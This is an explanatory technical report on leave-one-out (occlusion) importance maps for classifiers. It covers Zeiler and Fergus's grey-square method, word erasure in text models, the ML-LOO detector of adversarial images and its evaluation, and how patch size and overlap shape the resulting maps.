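# Leave-one-out importance: scoring input regions by removing them one at a time

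## What it means to leave one region out

Leave-one-out importance is a method for finding which parts of an input a classifier relied on for a particular prediction. The user removes one part of the input, runs the classifier again and records how far the class score falls. Repeating this for every part gives each part a number. The numbers form an importance map, which for a photograph is usually shown as a coloured overlay. The method requires only the classifier's outputs, so it works equally well on a neural network, a decision tree or a commercial service whose internals are hidden. For images it is often called occlusion, because removing part of a picture in practice means covering a patch of it.

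### Classifiers and class scores

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. For an image classifier, the input is a grid of pixel values, with three per pixel (red, green and blue) in a colour picture. The network in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers, and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes. Training on 1.3 million labelled images set the internal weights that determine how the network gets from pixels to probabilities, but inspecting those weights does not show which pixels decided a given prediction.

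Most such networks produce their output in two stages. They first compute a raw score for each class, called the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns all the logits together into probabilities, by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, has a worked example in which the logits for cat, chicken and dog are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.09, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

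The softmax keeps the classes in the same order, and its output depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to all three logits would not change the probabilities. The chicken logit is 1.2 higher than the cat logit, which makes chicken about 3.3 times as probable as cat whatever the third logit is. But each class's probability depends on every logit, so if the cat logit rose, the probability of chicken would fall even if the chicken logit stayed at 2.2.

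The class score is the number a classifier gives to one class for one input. It can be the logit or the probability, and the literature on leave-one-out uses both. Many authors call the probability of the top class the classifier's confidence.

### The leave-one-out score

Let $x$ be the input, $c$ the class in question and $f_c(x)$ the class score. A region $R$ is the part of the input that goes in one step: a square patch, a segment that follows the outline of an object, a single pixel value, or a word in a sentence. The leave-one-out score of $R$ is the class score of the full input minus the class score with that region replaced:

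$$s_c(R) = f_c(x) - f_c(x_{R \to r})$$

where $x_{R \to r}$ is the same input with a replacement $r$, such as grey or black pixels, where $R$ used to be. An image needs some replacement because a network built for 150,528 numbers cannot run on fewer, so the removal is only simulated. In text one can often just delete the word.

The user can choose any class $c$. Most users choose the class the classifier predicted, but for a photograph of a dog beside a cat, they can make one map for "dog" and another for "cat". The same patch may score high on one map and low on the other.

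The Gradient's *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* gives an example using a photograph of a Doberman that an image network classifies with 95% confidence. A 3 by 3 grid divides the picture into nine cells, and the procedure sets the pixels in one cell at a time to zero. This takes ten runs of the classifier, one on the full picture and nine on the masked versions. Masking the top-centre cell lowers the confidence to 67%, the largest drop of the nine, so that cell's leave-one-out score is 0.95 − 0.67 = 0.28.

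The effect is measured in probability. Removing the cell lowered the confidence by 28 percentage points, to 67%, and those points went to the other classes because the probabilities always sum to one. The original class is still far ahead, so someone who only checked whether the predicted label changed would have concluded that the cell made no difference.

### Positive, zero and negative scores

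Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, define the same quantity for words and point out that its sign is opposite to that of the change in confidence. A positive importance score means that removing the region lowered the class score, so the region was raising it, given the rest of the input. A score of zero means that removing the region left the class score unchanged. A negative score means that removing the region raised the class score, so the region was counting against the class.

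Negative scores are easiest to see in text. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) trained networks to sort film reviews into five grades from strongly negative to strongly positive, then erased one word at a time and measured the effect on the correct grade. One negative review reads "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". Their best network did better on it without the word "revelatory", which scored −0.90. In a strongly positive review of "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", the word "bonehead" scored −0.82. Because scores are measured against the correct grade, not the predicted one, a negative score marks a word that pushed the network away from the correct grade. Li and colleagues used such words to sort the network's errors. Several came from reviews that concede a point before arguing the opposite,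 others from irony, and others from plot description, where a word like "shame" doesn't describe the quality of the film.

These numbers are not simple differences in probability. Li and colleagues measured the relative change in the negative logarithm of the correct grade's probability. On that scale −0.90 means that the quantity shrank to a tenth: a correct grade that had a probability of 10% with the word would have about 79% without it. In the other direction the scale has no ceiling. "Masterpiece" averaged 104 over the test examples that contained it, which corresponds, for instance, to a fall from 99% to about 35%. (The formula as printed in the paper would give all these values the opposite sign; the tables follow the convention used here, with positive scores where removal hurts.)

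How far to trust a negative score is open to dispute. Wallace and colleagues replaced "great" in positive reviews with "awesome", "wonderful" or "impressive", and put "terribly" in front of the new word. They ranked the words in each of the 66 resulting sentences from most negative score to least, and "terribly" had an average rank of 1.68. They count this as a failure of the method, because "terribly" strengthens the praise in these sentences. But the network's confidence in "positive" did rise when the word was removed. If the network treats "terribly" as a sign of a negative review in any context, the score accurately describes a crude classifier. Wallace and colleagues blame the confidence of neural networks, which they regard as a poor measure of how certain a model should be.

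### A comparison with one factor changed

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) traces the reasoning behind leaving one region out to the method of difference, one of John Stuart Mill's five nineteenth-century methods for inferring causes. The method compares a case in which something happens with a case in which it does not. If the two cases agree in every circumstance except one, that circumstance is the cause of the difference, or an indispensable part of the cause. Psychologists call the everyday version a subtractive counterfactual, in which a person imagines an event away and asks whether the outcome would have been the same. After a car crash, for example, people may wonder whether it would still have happened if the driver had not taken that route.

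A classifier is unusually well suited to Mill's method of comparing two cases that differ in only one respect. Such pairs rarely occur in history or medicine, but here the user makes the second case by editing the first. A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input, so a single run of each is enough. The class score also shows the size of the effect, whereas Mill asked only whether it occurs. The weak point is the condition that only one thing may differ, because covering the dog's face with a grey square removes the face but also adds the square.

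Leaving a region out measures its causal effect on the classifier's output. Covert and colleagues distinguish this from causation in the world, which is hard to establish from observational data. If covering a collar lowers the score for "dog", the collar was raising that score, even though collars do not make animals into dogs.

Covert and colleagues find that 26 published explanation methods all work by removing features, and they describe each method by three choices: how it removes a feature, which model output it examines, and how it summarizes the results. Leave-one-out fixes only the third choice, since it removes regions one at a time and compares each result with that for the full input. It doesn't specify what replaces a region or which class score to measure, so two people who both say they used leave-one-out may have computed quite different things.

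### Training examples, retraining and gradients

Leave-one-out importance changes only the input to a trained model. In statistics, "leave-one-out" more often refers to leaving out a training example. Leave-one-out cross-validation trains a model on all examples but one, tests it on the one held back, and repeats this for every example to estimate how well the model will do on new cases. A related technique measures how much one training example influenced a model by training with and without it.

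Leaving a region out is also different from retraining a model without a feature, which statisticians call leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is their word for an input feature). LOCO produces a second model, which can learn to rely on the remaining features. An experiment by Li and colleagues shows how much the two results can differ. They trained small networks on tasks such as labelling words as nouns or verbs. Each word entered the network as a GloVe vector, a ready-made list of 50 numbers, and they set one position at a time to zero. On almost every task, the 31st position dominated. When they removed that position and retrained the network, the 26th dominated instead. When they removed both and retrained it again, importance spread over most of the remaining positions, and performance did not drop.

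The 31st position was therefore vital to the first network, even though the task could be done without it. Li and colleagues found that both positions track how common a word is, and they concluded that the remaining positions hold enough information to replace them. In this report, a leave-one-out score measures how much a trained network depends on a position, so it comes from zeroing that position without retraining. Retraining tests whether the task can be done without the position.

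Gradient methods answer a question that looks similar. The gradient of the class score gives the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the network yields it for every pixel at once. Wallace and colleagues show how the two are related for words. If $v_i$ is the vector of numbers that represents word $i$, then treating the classifier as a straight line gives

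$$f_c(x) - f_c(x_{-i}) \approx \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial v_i} \cdot v_i$$

where $x_{-i}$ is the sentence without the word. The approximation is good where the classifier really is close to linear between the two inputs, and it can be very poor where the probability has levelled off. Suppose that a classifier has two classes, that one bright region puts the logit of the top class 6 above the other in proportion to its brightness, and that nothing else in the picture matters. The probability is then 0.998. At that point the curve is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025 per unit of logit, so the gradient predicts that blacking out the region will cost 6 × 0.0025, or 0.015. Actually blacking it out brings the two logits level and the probability down to 0.5, a loss of about 0.50.

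### Early history

Explanations of this type predate the neural networks that made them popular. In 2008, Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko published a general method for explaining single classifications, which compares a model's prediction with and without knowledge of one feature's value. Vincent Lemaire and colleagues published a related method the same year. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016) dates the first visualizations for convolutional networks, the image classifiers that pass small learned filters over a picture, to 2013. That year Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs, and a month later Karen Simonyan and colleagues published maps based on the gradient. Grün and colleagues class the grey square as an "input modification" method, which treats the network as a black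 box. In 2016, Li and colleagues applied the idea to language by erasing words and also units inside the network. They also trained a second system to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. Wallace and colleagues credit them with the version for words, which was called leave-one-out by 2018. In 2019, *ML-LOO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) applied leave-one-out to images one pixel value at a time, to detect pictures that an attacker had altered to fool the classifier.

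## The formulations of Zeiler and Fergus and of Yang et al.

The two best-known versions of leave-one-out for images use the same subtraction for different purposes. Zeiler and Fergus wanted pictures that a person could look at, while Yang et al. use the map only to compute a single number that separates ordinary images from doctored ones.

### A grey square moved across a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether their network located the object in a photograph or inferred its class from the surroundings, as a person might guess "boat" from a stretch of water. They covered part of the photograph with a grey square and ran the network, then repeated this with the square in different positions until it had covered the whole photograph. For each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class and plotted it at the square's location.

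The plot shows $f_c(x_{R \to r})$, the second term of the leave-one-out score, without subtracting it from $f_c(x)$. For the Doberman with its top-centre cell masked, the plotted value would be 0.67, while the leave-one-out score is 0.28. Since $f_c(x)$ is the same for every position, the two maps have the same pattern with the colours reversed, and low values on the plot mark the important places. Only the sign of the score is lost. The score is negative where the grey square raises the probability, but a reader can't identify these positions on the plot without knowing the probability for the uncovered photograph.

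Zeiler and Fergus recorded two other quantities in the same runs. The first was the most probable label at each position of the square, which gives a map of class names across the photograph. The second was the total activity of one feature map, the grid of responses that a learned filter produces in a convolutional layer. They used the fifth layer, the highest convolutional layer in this network, which has 256 feature maps. For each photograph, they chose the layer-5 map with the strongest response to the uncovered picture, added up its activity over all positions in the grid, and plotted how the total changed as the square moved. The paper doesn't give the size of the square or the distance between its positions, so its description of the procedure is incomplete.

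They show the results for three photographs:

- **A Pomeranian with a ball.** The strongest layer-5 map responds to the dog's face. Covering the face lowers the activity of that map, and the probability of "pomeranian" drops sharply. At most positions of the square the top label stays "pomeranian", but when the square hides the face and leaves the ball visible, the top label is "tennis ball".
- **A car with text on it.** The strongest layer-5 map responds to the text. The probability of the correct class, however, is most sensitive to the wheel.
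- **A scene with several objects, including a dog.** The strongest layer-5 map picks out faces, while the probability of the correct class falls most when the square covers the dog.

The label map shows which class becomes most probable when part of the image is covered. The probability map shows only that the probability of "pomeranian" fell, which implies that other classes gained but doesn't identify them. Here the ball was in view all along, and its class became the most probable once the face was covered.

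In the photographs of the car and of the several objects, the most active feature map responds to a different region from the one that matters most to the classifier. Zeiler and Fergus explain this by noting that the classifier uses many feature maps together. A map can respond strongly to a face and still have little effect on the probability of a dog class, because the layers above it may give it little weight for that class. Covering regions of the image and measuring the change in the class score is therefore a more direct test of what a prediction depends on than finding the most active part of the network and seeing what activates it.

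Zeiler and Fergus watched the feature map for a separate reason, to check another method in the same paper. This was a "deconvolutional" network that runs the layers in reverse. It keeps the activity of one feature map, sets everything else in that layer to zero, and works back down to the pixels to reconstruct the pattern that caused the activity. The reconstruction could be an artefact of the reverse procedure. The grey square provided independent evidence that it was not, because the feature map's activity fell strongly when the square covered the part of the photograph that appeared in the reconstruction.

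Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network is "highly sensitive to local structure in the image" and does not rely only on the broad scene. Their maps support this for three photographs they selected, but they report no count over a larger set. The maps do not rule out some use of context, since a probability can depend on both the object and the background. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a layer-5 feature map that responds to grass in the background and not to the objects in front of it.

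### Masking the same part of five dogs

In a second experiment Zeiler and Fergus asked whether the network has anything like a concept of "left eye" that carries over from one dog to another. Nothing in its design provides for this. They drew five photographs of dogs facing the camera at random and masked the same part of the face in each, for example every left eye. They then measured the effect on all the features in one layer and left the class score aside. For photograph $i$ and layer $l$ they computed

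$$\epsilon_i^l = x_i^l - \tilde{x}_i^l$$

where $x_i^l$ is the list of feature values for the original photograph and $\tilde{x}_i^l$ the list for the masked one. This is a leave-one-out score for every feature in the layer at once. If the network treats left eyes alike, masking them should push the same features up and the same features down in all five photographs. The measure of inconsistency compares the signs of the changes for each pair of photographs:

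$$\Delta_l = \sum_{i \neq j} \mathcal{H}\big(\mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_i^l),\, \mathrm{sign}(\epsilon_j^l)\big)$$

The Hamming distance $\mathcal{H}$ counts the places where two lists differ. A lower value means masking had a more consistent effect. The published values are far below 1, so they must be averages over features and pairs, although the formula shows a plain sum. As a control, Zeiler and Fergus also masked random parts of the dogs.

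| Part masked | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random part | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

In layer 5, masking an eye changed the features more consistently than masking a random part, and the margins of error do not overlap. The margins for the nose and a random part do overlap. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network establishes "some degree of correspondence" between the parts of different dogs. Five photographs could not support a much stronger conclusion.

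In layer 7, just below the softmax, the gap almost disappears. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be distinguishing between breeds, and so no longer represent different dogs' eyes as the same feature. The results fit this explanation only loosely, because the values for the eyes hardly change between the layers. The gap closes mainly because random masks have a more consistent effect in layer 7 than in layer 5. The two layers also differ in size and type, so comparing their values directly is risky.

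### One pixel value at a time

Six years later Yang and colleagues took up leave-one-out to detect adversarial images, the pictures that an attacker has altered to fool a classifier. The changes are usually too slight for a person to notice. The authors claim no credit for the scoring method, which they attribute to Zeiler and Fergus and to Li and colleagues. They write it as

$$\phi(x)_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c, \qquad c = \arg\max_j f(x)_j$$

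Here $f(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, $c$ is the most probable class, and $x_{(i)}$ is the image with feature $i$ set to a reference value such as 0. Setting a colour value to 0 makes it dark, not strictly absent. The left-hand side is the leave-one-out score of feature $i$.

A feature here is a single number in the input. Images in the CIFAR-10 dataset measure 32 by 32 pixels with three colours, so each has 3,072 features. Removing one feature changes the red, green or blue value of one pixel and leaves that pixel's other two values unchanged. The map $\phi(x)$ has the same shape as the image, and computing it takes one run of the network per feature.

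The class $c$ is the true class for an ordinary image that the network classifies correctly, and the false class induced by the attacker for an adversarial image. Comparing the maps before and after an attack therefore compares the support for, say, "cat" in the original with the support for "dog" in the altered copy.

### Why the scores spread out

Yang and colleagues plotted the scores of CIFAR-10 images before and after an attack, and the maps looked clearly different even though the photographs did not. Most scores were close to zero on the original images but were more spread out in both directions on the adversarial ones, which they call feature disagreement. Most adversarial images also had a wider spread than an arbitrary natural image. A detector needs this second result because in use it has no original to compare against.

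Yang et al. conjecture that attacks tend to push images into an unstable region of the classifier's decision surface, where small changes have large effects. The softmax alone would produce part of this effect. Suppose that in a two-class classifier, setting one pixel value to 0 lowers the lead of the top logit by 0.1. If the lead was 6, the probability of the top class falls from 0.9975 to 0.9973. If the two logits were level, it falls from 0.500 to 0.475, a drop about a hundred times as large. An attack designed to make the smallest possible change stops soon after the wrong class moves ahead, when the two logits are nearly level. The softmax then magnifies all the leave-one-out scores of the image, regardless of its content.

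To turn the spread into one number, they tried three measures. The standard deviation is the usual one. The median absolute deviation is the median distance of the scores from their own median. The interquartile range, or IQR, is the distance between the 25th and the 75th percentile, and so the width of the middle half of the scores:

$$\mathrm{IQR}(\phi(x)) = Q_{0.75}(\phi(x)) - Q_{0.25}(\phi(x))$$

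Outliers affect the three measures differently. If one pixel value out of 3,072 scores 0.30 and all the others score zero, the standard deviation is about 0.005 and the IQR is zero. The IQR is wide only if a large share of the pixel values have scores away from the centre. All three worked in Yang and colleagues' tests, but the IQR separated the images best under each of the three attacks they tried.

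The simplest form of the detector computes the 3,072 scores, takes their IQR and flags the image if the IQR exceeds a threshold. Shuffling the scores over the picture would leave the IQR unchanged, so the detector ignores where the scores lie, which is the information Zeiler and Fergus's maps were made to show.

Yang et al. also tried the same threshold with Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a straight path from a blank reference image to the real one. This combination detected adversarial images, but less well than leave-one-out.

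### Adding the middle layers

An attacker can defeat the simple detector by pushing further. The C&W attack, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2 + \alpha \max\Big\{F(x')_y - \max_{j \neq y} F(x')_j + \kappa,\; 0\Big\}$$

where $F$ gives the logits, $y$ is the true class and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term keeps the change small. The second is a penalty that vanishes only when some wrong class leads the true class by at least $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 0$ the search ends at the boundary between the classes. With $\kappa = 50$ it continues until the network is almost certain of the wrong answer, and then the probability is on the flat part of its curve again and the scores shrink. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the IQR of the output scores does poorly when the confidence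 of the adversarial images varies.

Their remedy is to look inside the network. An adversarial image begins as a near copy of the original and ends up in a different class, so its internal representation must drift away from the original's gradually, layer by layer. The authors expected neurons in the middle layers to show signs of uncertainty even where the output shows none. For a neuron $n$ with activity $f_n(x)$, the leave-one-out score of feature $i$ is

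$$\phi_{f_n}(x)_i = f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)})$$

Zeiler and Fergus had made the same move when they plotted the activity of a feature map under the grey square. It needs no additional runs, since every run of the network computes the middle layers anyway. Each selected neuron now has its own set of scores and its own IQR, here written $D_n$. Neurons differ in scale, so the authors combine these values with a logistic regression, a simple classifier that gives each input a weight:

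$$P(\text{adversarial}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_n w_n D_n)}}$$

This is multi-layer leave-one-out, or ML-LOO. Unlike the simple version, which uses only the output scores, it needs access to the inside of the network and examples of adversarial images to learn the weights $w_n$ and the constant $b$.

### How well the detector worked

Yang and colleagues tested ML-LOO on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100 (100 classes). They used a small convolutional network for MNIST, and trained a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet, both standard deep image networks, for each of the other two. They ran six attacks. Some limit the largest change to any pixel value, some limit the overall size of the change, and one limits the number of values changed. Each attack produced 2,000 adversarial images from correctly classified test images. They trained the detectors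 on half of these and the 1,000 natural images they came from, and tested them on the other half and its originals.

The results are given as AUCs and detection rates. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the detector scores a random adversarial image higher than a random natural one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is closer to practical use. The user sets the threshold so that, for example, 1% of natural images trigger an alarm, then measures the share of adversarial images that exceed it. The results for ML-LOO under the C&W attack were as follows.

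| Images and network | AUC | Detected at 1% false alarms | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network | 1.000 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.995 | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.977 | 33% | 84% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 0.967 | 33% | 70% | 92% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 0.958 | 7% | 66% | 88% |

The AUC falls only slightly from top to bottom, but the detection rate at 1% false alarms drops sharply. Suppose a service receives 10,000 images, 10 of them adversarial. A threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate would produce about 100 false alarms. It would detect eight or nine of the ten attacks with the CIFAR-10 ResNet, but probably at most one with the CIFAR-100 DenseNet.

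The 7% may be a misprint. For the CIFAR-100 DenseNet, the published figures for the C&W attack are identical to those for JSMA, the attack that changes as few pixel values as possible, for all four detectors compared. Two other pairs of attacks on that network also have identical figures, so one set of three attacks' figures seems to be a copy of the other. The general pattern does not depend on the 7%, since the rates of 33% on two other networks also show it.

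The three competing detectors also use information from inside the network. LID estimates how many dimensions the data have around an image's internal representation. The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from that representation to the typical ones of each class, and KD+BU combines the local density of the training data with an estimate of the network's uncertainty. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet under the C&W attack, LID had an AUC of 0.990, close to ML-LOO's 0.995. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, LID detected 55% of the adversarial images and ML-LOO detected 86%. ML-LOO did worse than the Mahalanobis detector on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet under the same attack, detecting 33% at that rate compared with 48%.

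These figures are for detectors trained on the same attack they faced. Yang and colleagues ran two tests of what happens otherwise. In the first, they trained on C&W images with many different confidence margins. ML-LOO reached an AUC of 0.840 on other images from the same mixture, while none of its rivals exceeded 0.65. It scored 0.988 on high-confidence images, so the extra layers solve the problem they were added for. But a regression trained on a mixture does much less well on images near the boundary, and ML-LOO scored only 0.711 on those with a margin of zero.

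In the second test, they trained on the C&W attack and tested on the other five. ML-LOO kept an AUC of at least 0.984 on three of them. Its AUC fell from 0.999 to 0.879 on PGD, which takes many small steps along the gradient, and from 0.997 to 0.796 on FGSM, which takes a single large step. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected only 4% of the FGSM images, compared with 82% for a detector trained on FGSM.

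### An attacker who knows the detector

In all these tests, the attacker did not know about the detector. Yang and colleagues also simulated an attacker who knows exactly how it works and looks for an image that fools the CIFAR-10 ResNet while keeping the spread of its scores below the threshold. Their attack adds a penalty for excessive spread to the C&W formula and raises the penalty's weight until the detector, set to a 5% false alarm rate, no longer flags the image.

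This attacker fooled both the network and a simple detector that used only the standard deviation of the output scores on 93% of the images. The average size of the change rose only from 0.31 to 0.43. The attacker succeeded on 52% of the images against ML-LOO with the standard deviation, and on 36% against ML-LOO with the IQR, with changes more than three times as large as in an attack on an undefended network.

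The authors regard this as competitive performance under the strongest kind of attack. A defender may be less satisfied with a detector that fails on 36% of the images, and the true failure rate may be higher. The IQR has no usable gradient, so the simulated attacker used the standard deviation instead, assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. An attacker with a better approximation might succeed more often.

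### Later findings about such detectors

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to be suspicious of good detection results. He proves that anyone with a detector that works against all changes up to size $\epsilon$ can build a classifier that resists all changes up to $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts an image, the classifier uses the label that comes with it. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts and uses its label. The search always succeeds because the original image lies within that distance. Any image it finds is at most $\epsilon$ from the original, and within that range the detector never accepts a wrong label.

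The search is far too slow for practical use, but the result can be used to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. Classifiers that resist attacks have proved very hard to build, and excellent results for a detector imply that its makers have unknowingly built one. Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them, including LID, the Mahalanobis method and KD+BU, implied classifiers far more robust than any known. He thinks the main cause is that most authors test against fixed attacks rather than an attacker who adapts to the detector.

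ML-LOO is not one of the 14, but it is easy to apply Tramèr's calculation to it by adding up the false alarms, the missed attacks and the network's ordinary errors. Against the PGD attack with changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, ML-LOO missed 2% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the ResNet misclassified less than 14% of ordinary images, these figures would imply a classifier that is right more than 79% of the time under attacks of half that size. When Tramèr wrote, two years after ML-LOO, the best existing classifier was right about 79% of the time. Yang and colleagues' own simulation of an informed attacker already suggests that the figures for fixed attacks are too favourable.

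Bhusal, Clifford and colleagues (2024) tested the IQR directly in *PASA*. They object that ML-LOO needs examples of each attack in advance and requires a lot of computation, so they used a version that learns its threshold from natural images alone. Averaged over several attacks, its AUC was 0.90 on MNIST, 0.51 and 0.61 on CIFAR-10 with two different networks, and 0.65 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a collection of full-sized photographs in 1,000 classes, it was 0.45 and 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

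Bhusal and colleagues tested a variant of Yang and colleagues' detector that computed the scores with Integrated Gradients and left out the middle layers. Yang and colleagues had found that both choices weaken detection, so the result is weak evidence about the full ML-LOO. It does count against the claim that adversarial images always have the wider spread, at least for scores of this type. On ImageNet, the AUC under the C&W attack was 0.11 for one network and 0.15 for the other, so the natural image had the wider spread in most pairs, and a detector that flagged narrow spreads would have done well. The direction of the difference seems to depend on the attack and the images, and a user who does not know the attack cannot tell whether to flag wide or narrow spreads.

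Researchers still build detectors on attribution, the general term for methods that assign credit for an output. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses a different form of attribution and reports AUCs between 0.88 and 0.98 for detecting four attacks on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. PGD was the easiest to detect and FGSM the hardest.

### The two recipes side by side

The IQR's weakness as an alarm matters little for explaining a prediction, because it concerns a use of the scores and not their definition. The choices behind the definition matter more, and the two papers differ on almost all of them.

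| | Zeiler and Fergus | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Region | A square patch, moved across the image | One colour value of one pixel |
| Replacement | Grey | A reference value such as 0 |
| Class | The correct class | The class the network predicts |
| Quantity plotted | Probability with the patch covered (low means important), the most probable label, and the activity of one layer-5 feature map | Drop in probability for each pixel value, as a map and as a histogram |
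| Purpose | To see whether the network locates the object | To detect adversarial images from the spread of the scores |

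## Choosing the regions and counting the cost

Leave-one-out requires choosing a size and shape for the regions. If the region slides across the input, it also requires a step, the number of pixels the region moves between runs. Size and shape determine what the map can show and, together with any step, how many times the classifier has to run.

### Too small and too large

In a large image, a single pixel nearly always scores close to zero, which is why *CXPlain* (Schwab and Karlen, 2019) recommends grouping neighbouring pixels. A pixel usually resembles the pixels around it, so the network loses little information when one is removed. Each pixel is also a very small part of the image, about 0.1% at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.002% at 224 by 224.

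In the earlier example of a two-class classifier, one object puts the top logit 6 ahead. If the object's 10,000 pixels contribute equally, removing one pixel lowers the top class's probability by about 0.0000015. Removing a patch of 35 by 35 pixels inside the object cuts the lead from 6 to 5.265 and lowers the probability by 0.0027, and removing the whole object lowers it by 0.50. The 10,000 single-pixel scores add up to only 0.015, so a map of these scores would barely show the object, even though the prediction depends entirely on it.

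Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, show the same problem with patches. They placed a tennis ball 84 pixels wide on a 224-by-224-pixel black background and slid patches of five sizes over it. Patches 5, 17 and 29 pixels wide gave blank maps, because enough of the ball always remained in view. In a photograph of a white fence, even a 53-pixel patch made almost no difference.

They then repeated the test with a ball only 19 pixels wide. This time the marked area grew with the patch until it was much larger than the ball, because a patch $p$ pixels wide touches an object $w$ pixels wide from $w + p - 1$ positions in each direction. A 53-pixel patch can therefore mark an area up to 71 pixels wide around a 19-pixel ball. Large patches also merge the effects of separate features. If a dog's eyes are 30 pixels apart, a 53-pixel patch hides both from many positions. The map then shows one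 blob, and readers can't tell whether the classifier used one eye or both.

### How far the map depends on the size

Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of patch size on maps for 1,735 ImageNet photographs, using two standard networks and a version of each trained to resist adversarial changes. For each photograph, they compared a map made with a 29-pixel patch to maps made with patches of 5, 17, 41 and 53 pixels, always with a step of 3. They also compared maps made with a 53-pixel patch to maps made with patches one pixel smaller and one pixel larger. They measured how alike the maps were using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical maps.

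| Network | 29 pixels against 5, 17, 41 and 53 | 53 pixels against 52 and 54 |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| GoogLeNet, resistant | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| ResNet-50, resistant | 0.69 | 0.99 |

Bansal and colleagues also used each map to locate the main object and measured the error. Even changing the patch size by one pixel affected this error. When the patch varied between 52 and 54 pixels, the error had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points for GoogLeNet, whose average error was 35%, and 12 for ResNet-50, whose average was 46%.

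Two maps with low similarity can both be correct. Each shows what happens when a patch of a particular size covers part of the picture, and a bigger patch is a different intervention. A single map therefore depends on the patch size as well as the classifier.

Published mask sizes are often chosen for how the resulting map looks. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) mapped the class "tiger cat" on a photograph of a cat and a dog, using masks 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide. They chose 35 by 35 as "a good trade-off between sharp results and a smooth appearance". A mask that size covers about 2.4% of a 224 by 224 pixel image. It is a reasonable starting size, but the comparison used only one picture, and smoothness is no evidence that a map is accurate. The patches that produced blank maps of the large tennis ball were up to 29 pixels wide, only slightly smaller than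 the 35-pixel mask.

### Squares, overlapping windows and segments

The simplest layout is a grid of non-overlapping squares, like the nine cells over the Doberman. It takes little compute, but the grid lines are placed without regard to what is in the image. If a line runs through the dog's nose, removing either cell leaves half the nose visible, and both cells may score low.

Overlapping windows, made by using a step smaller than the patch, reduce this problem because at least one of them is likely to cover the nose completely. *Adaptive occlusion sensitivity analysis for visually explaining video recognition networks* (Uchiyama, Sogi and colleagues, 2022) uses masks twice as wide as the step, so four masks cover a typical pixel. With a 35-pixel patch and a step of 7, 25 masks cover it.

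Each pixel now belongs to several regions, and the user has to combine their scores. The usual way is to average them:

$$a(u) = \frac{1}{n(u)} \sum_{R \ni u} s_c(R)$$

Here $a(u)$ is the map's value at pixel $u$, the sum runs over all patches $R$ that cover $u$, and $n(u)$ is the number of those patches. Dividing by $n(u)$ matters at the borders. In the example with 25 patches per pixel, only one patch reaches each corner, so a plain sum would make the edges look unimportant. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, add each mask's score to every pixel it covered and then divide the whole map by its total. This does not correct for uneven coverage.

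Uchiyama and colleagues score each pixel by adding up the class scores from all the runs in which it stayed visible, rather than hidden. Hiding an important pixel lowers the class score, so its total leaves out only low-scoring runs and is therefore high. When every pixel is covered by the same number of masks, this method ranks the pixels exactly as adding up their leave-one-out scores would.

Bansal and colleagues instead plot each score at the centre of its patch and interpolate between the centres. The two approaches blur the picture differently. If a single pixel decides the prediction, plotting at the centres with a step of one pixel produces a flat square as wide as the patch. Averaging produces a bump that peaks at the decisive pixel and fades to zero one patch width away in each direction. The peak is easier to locate, but the faint outer part of the bump extends almost twice as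 far as the square.

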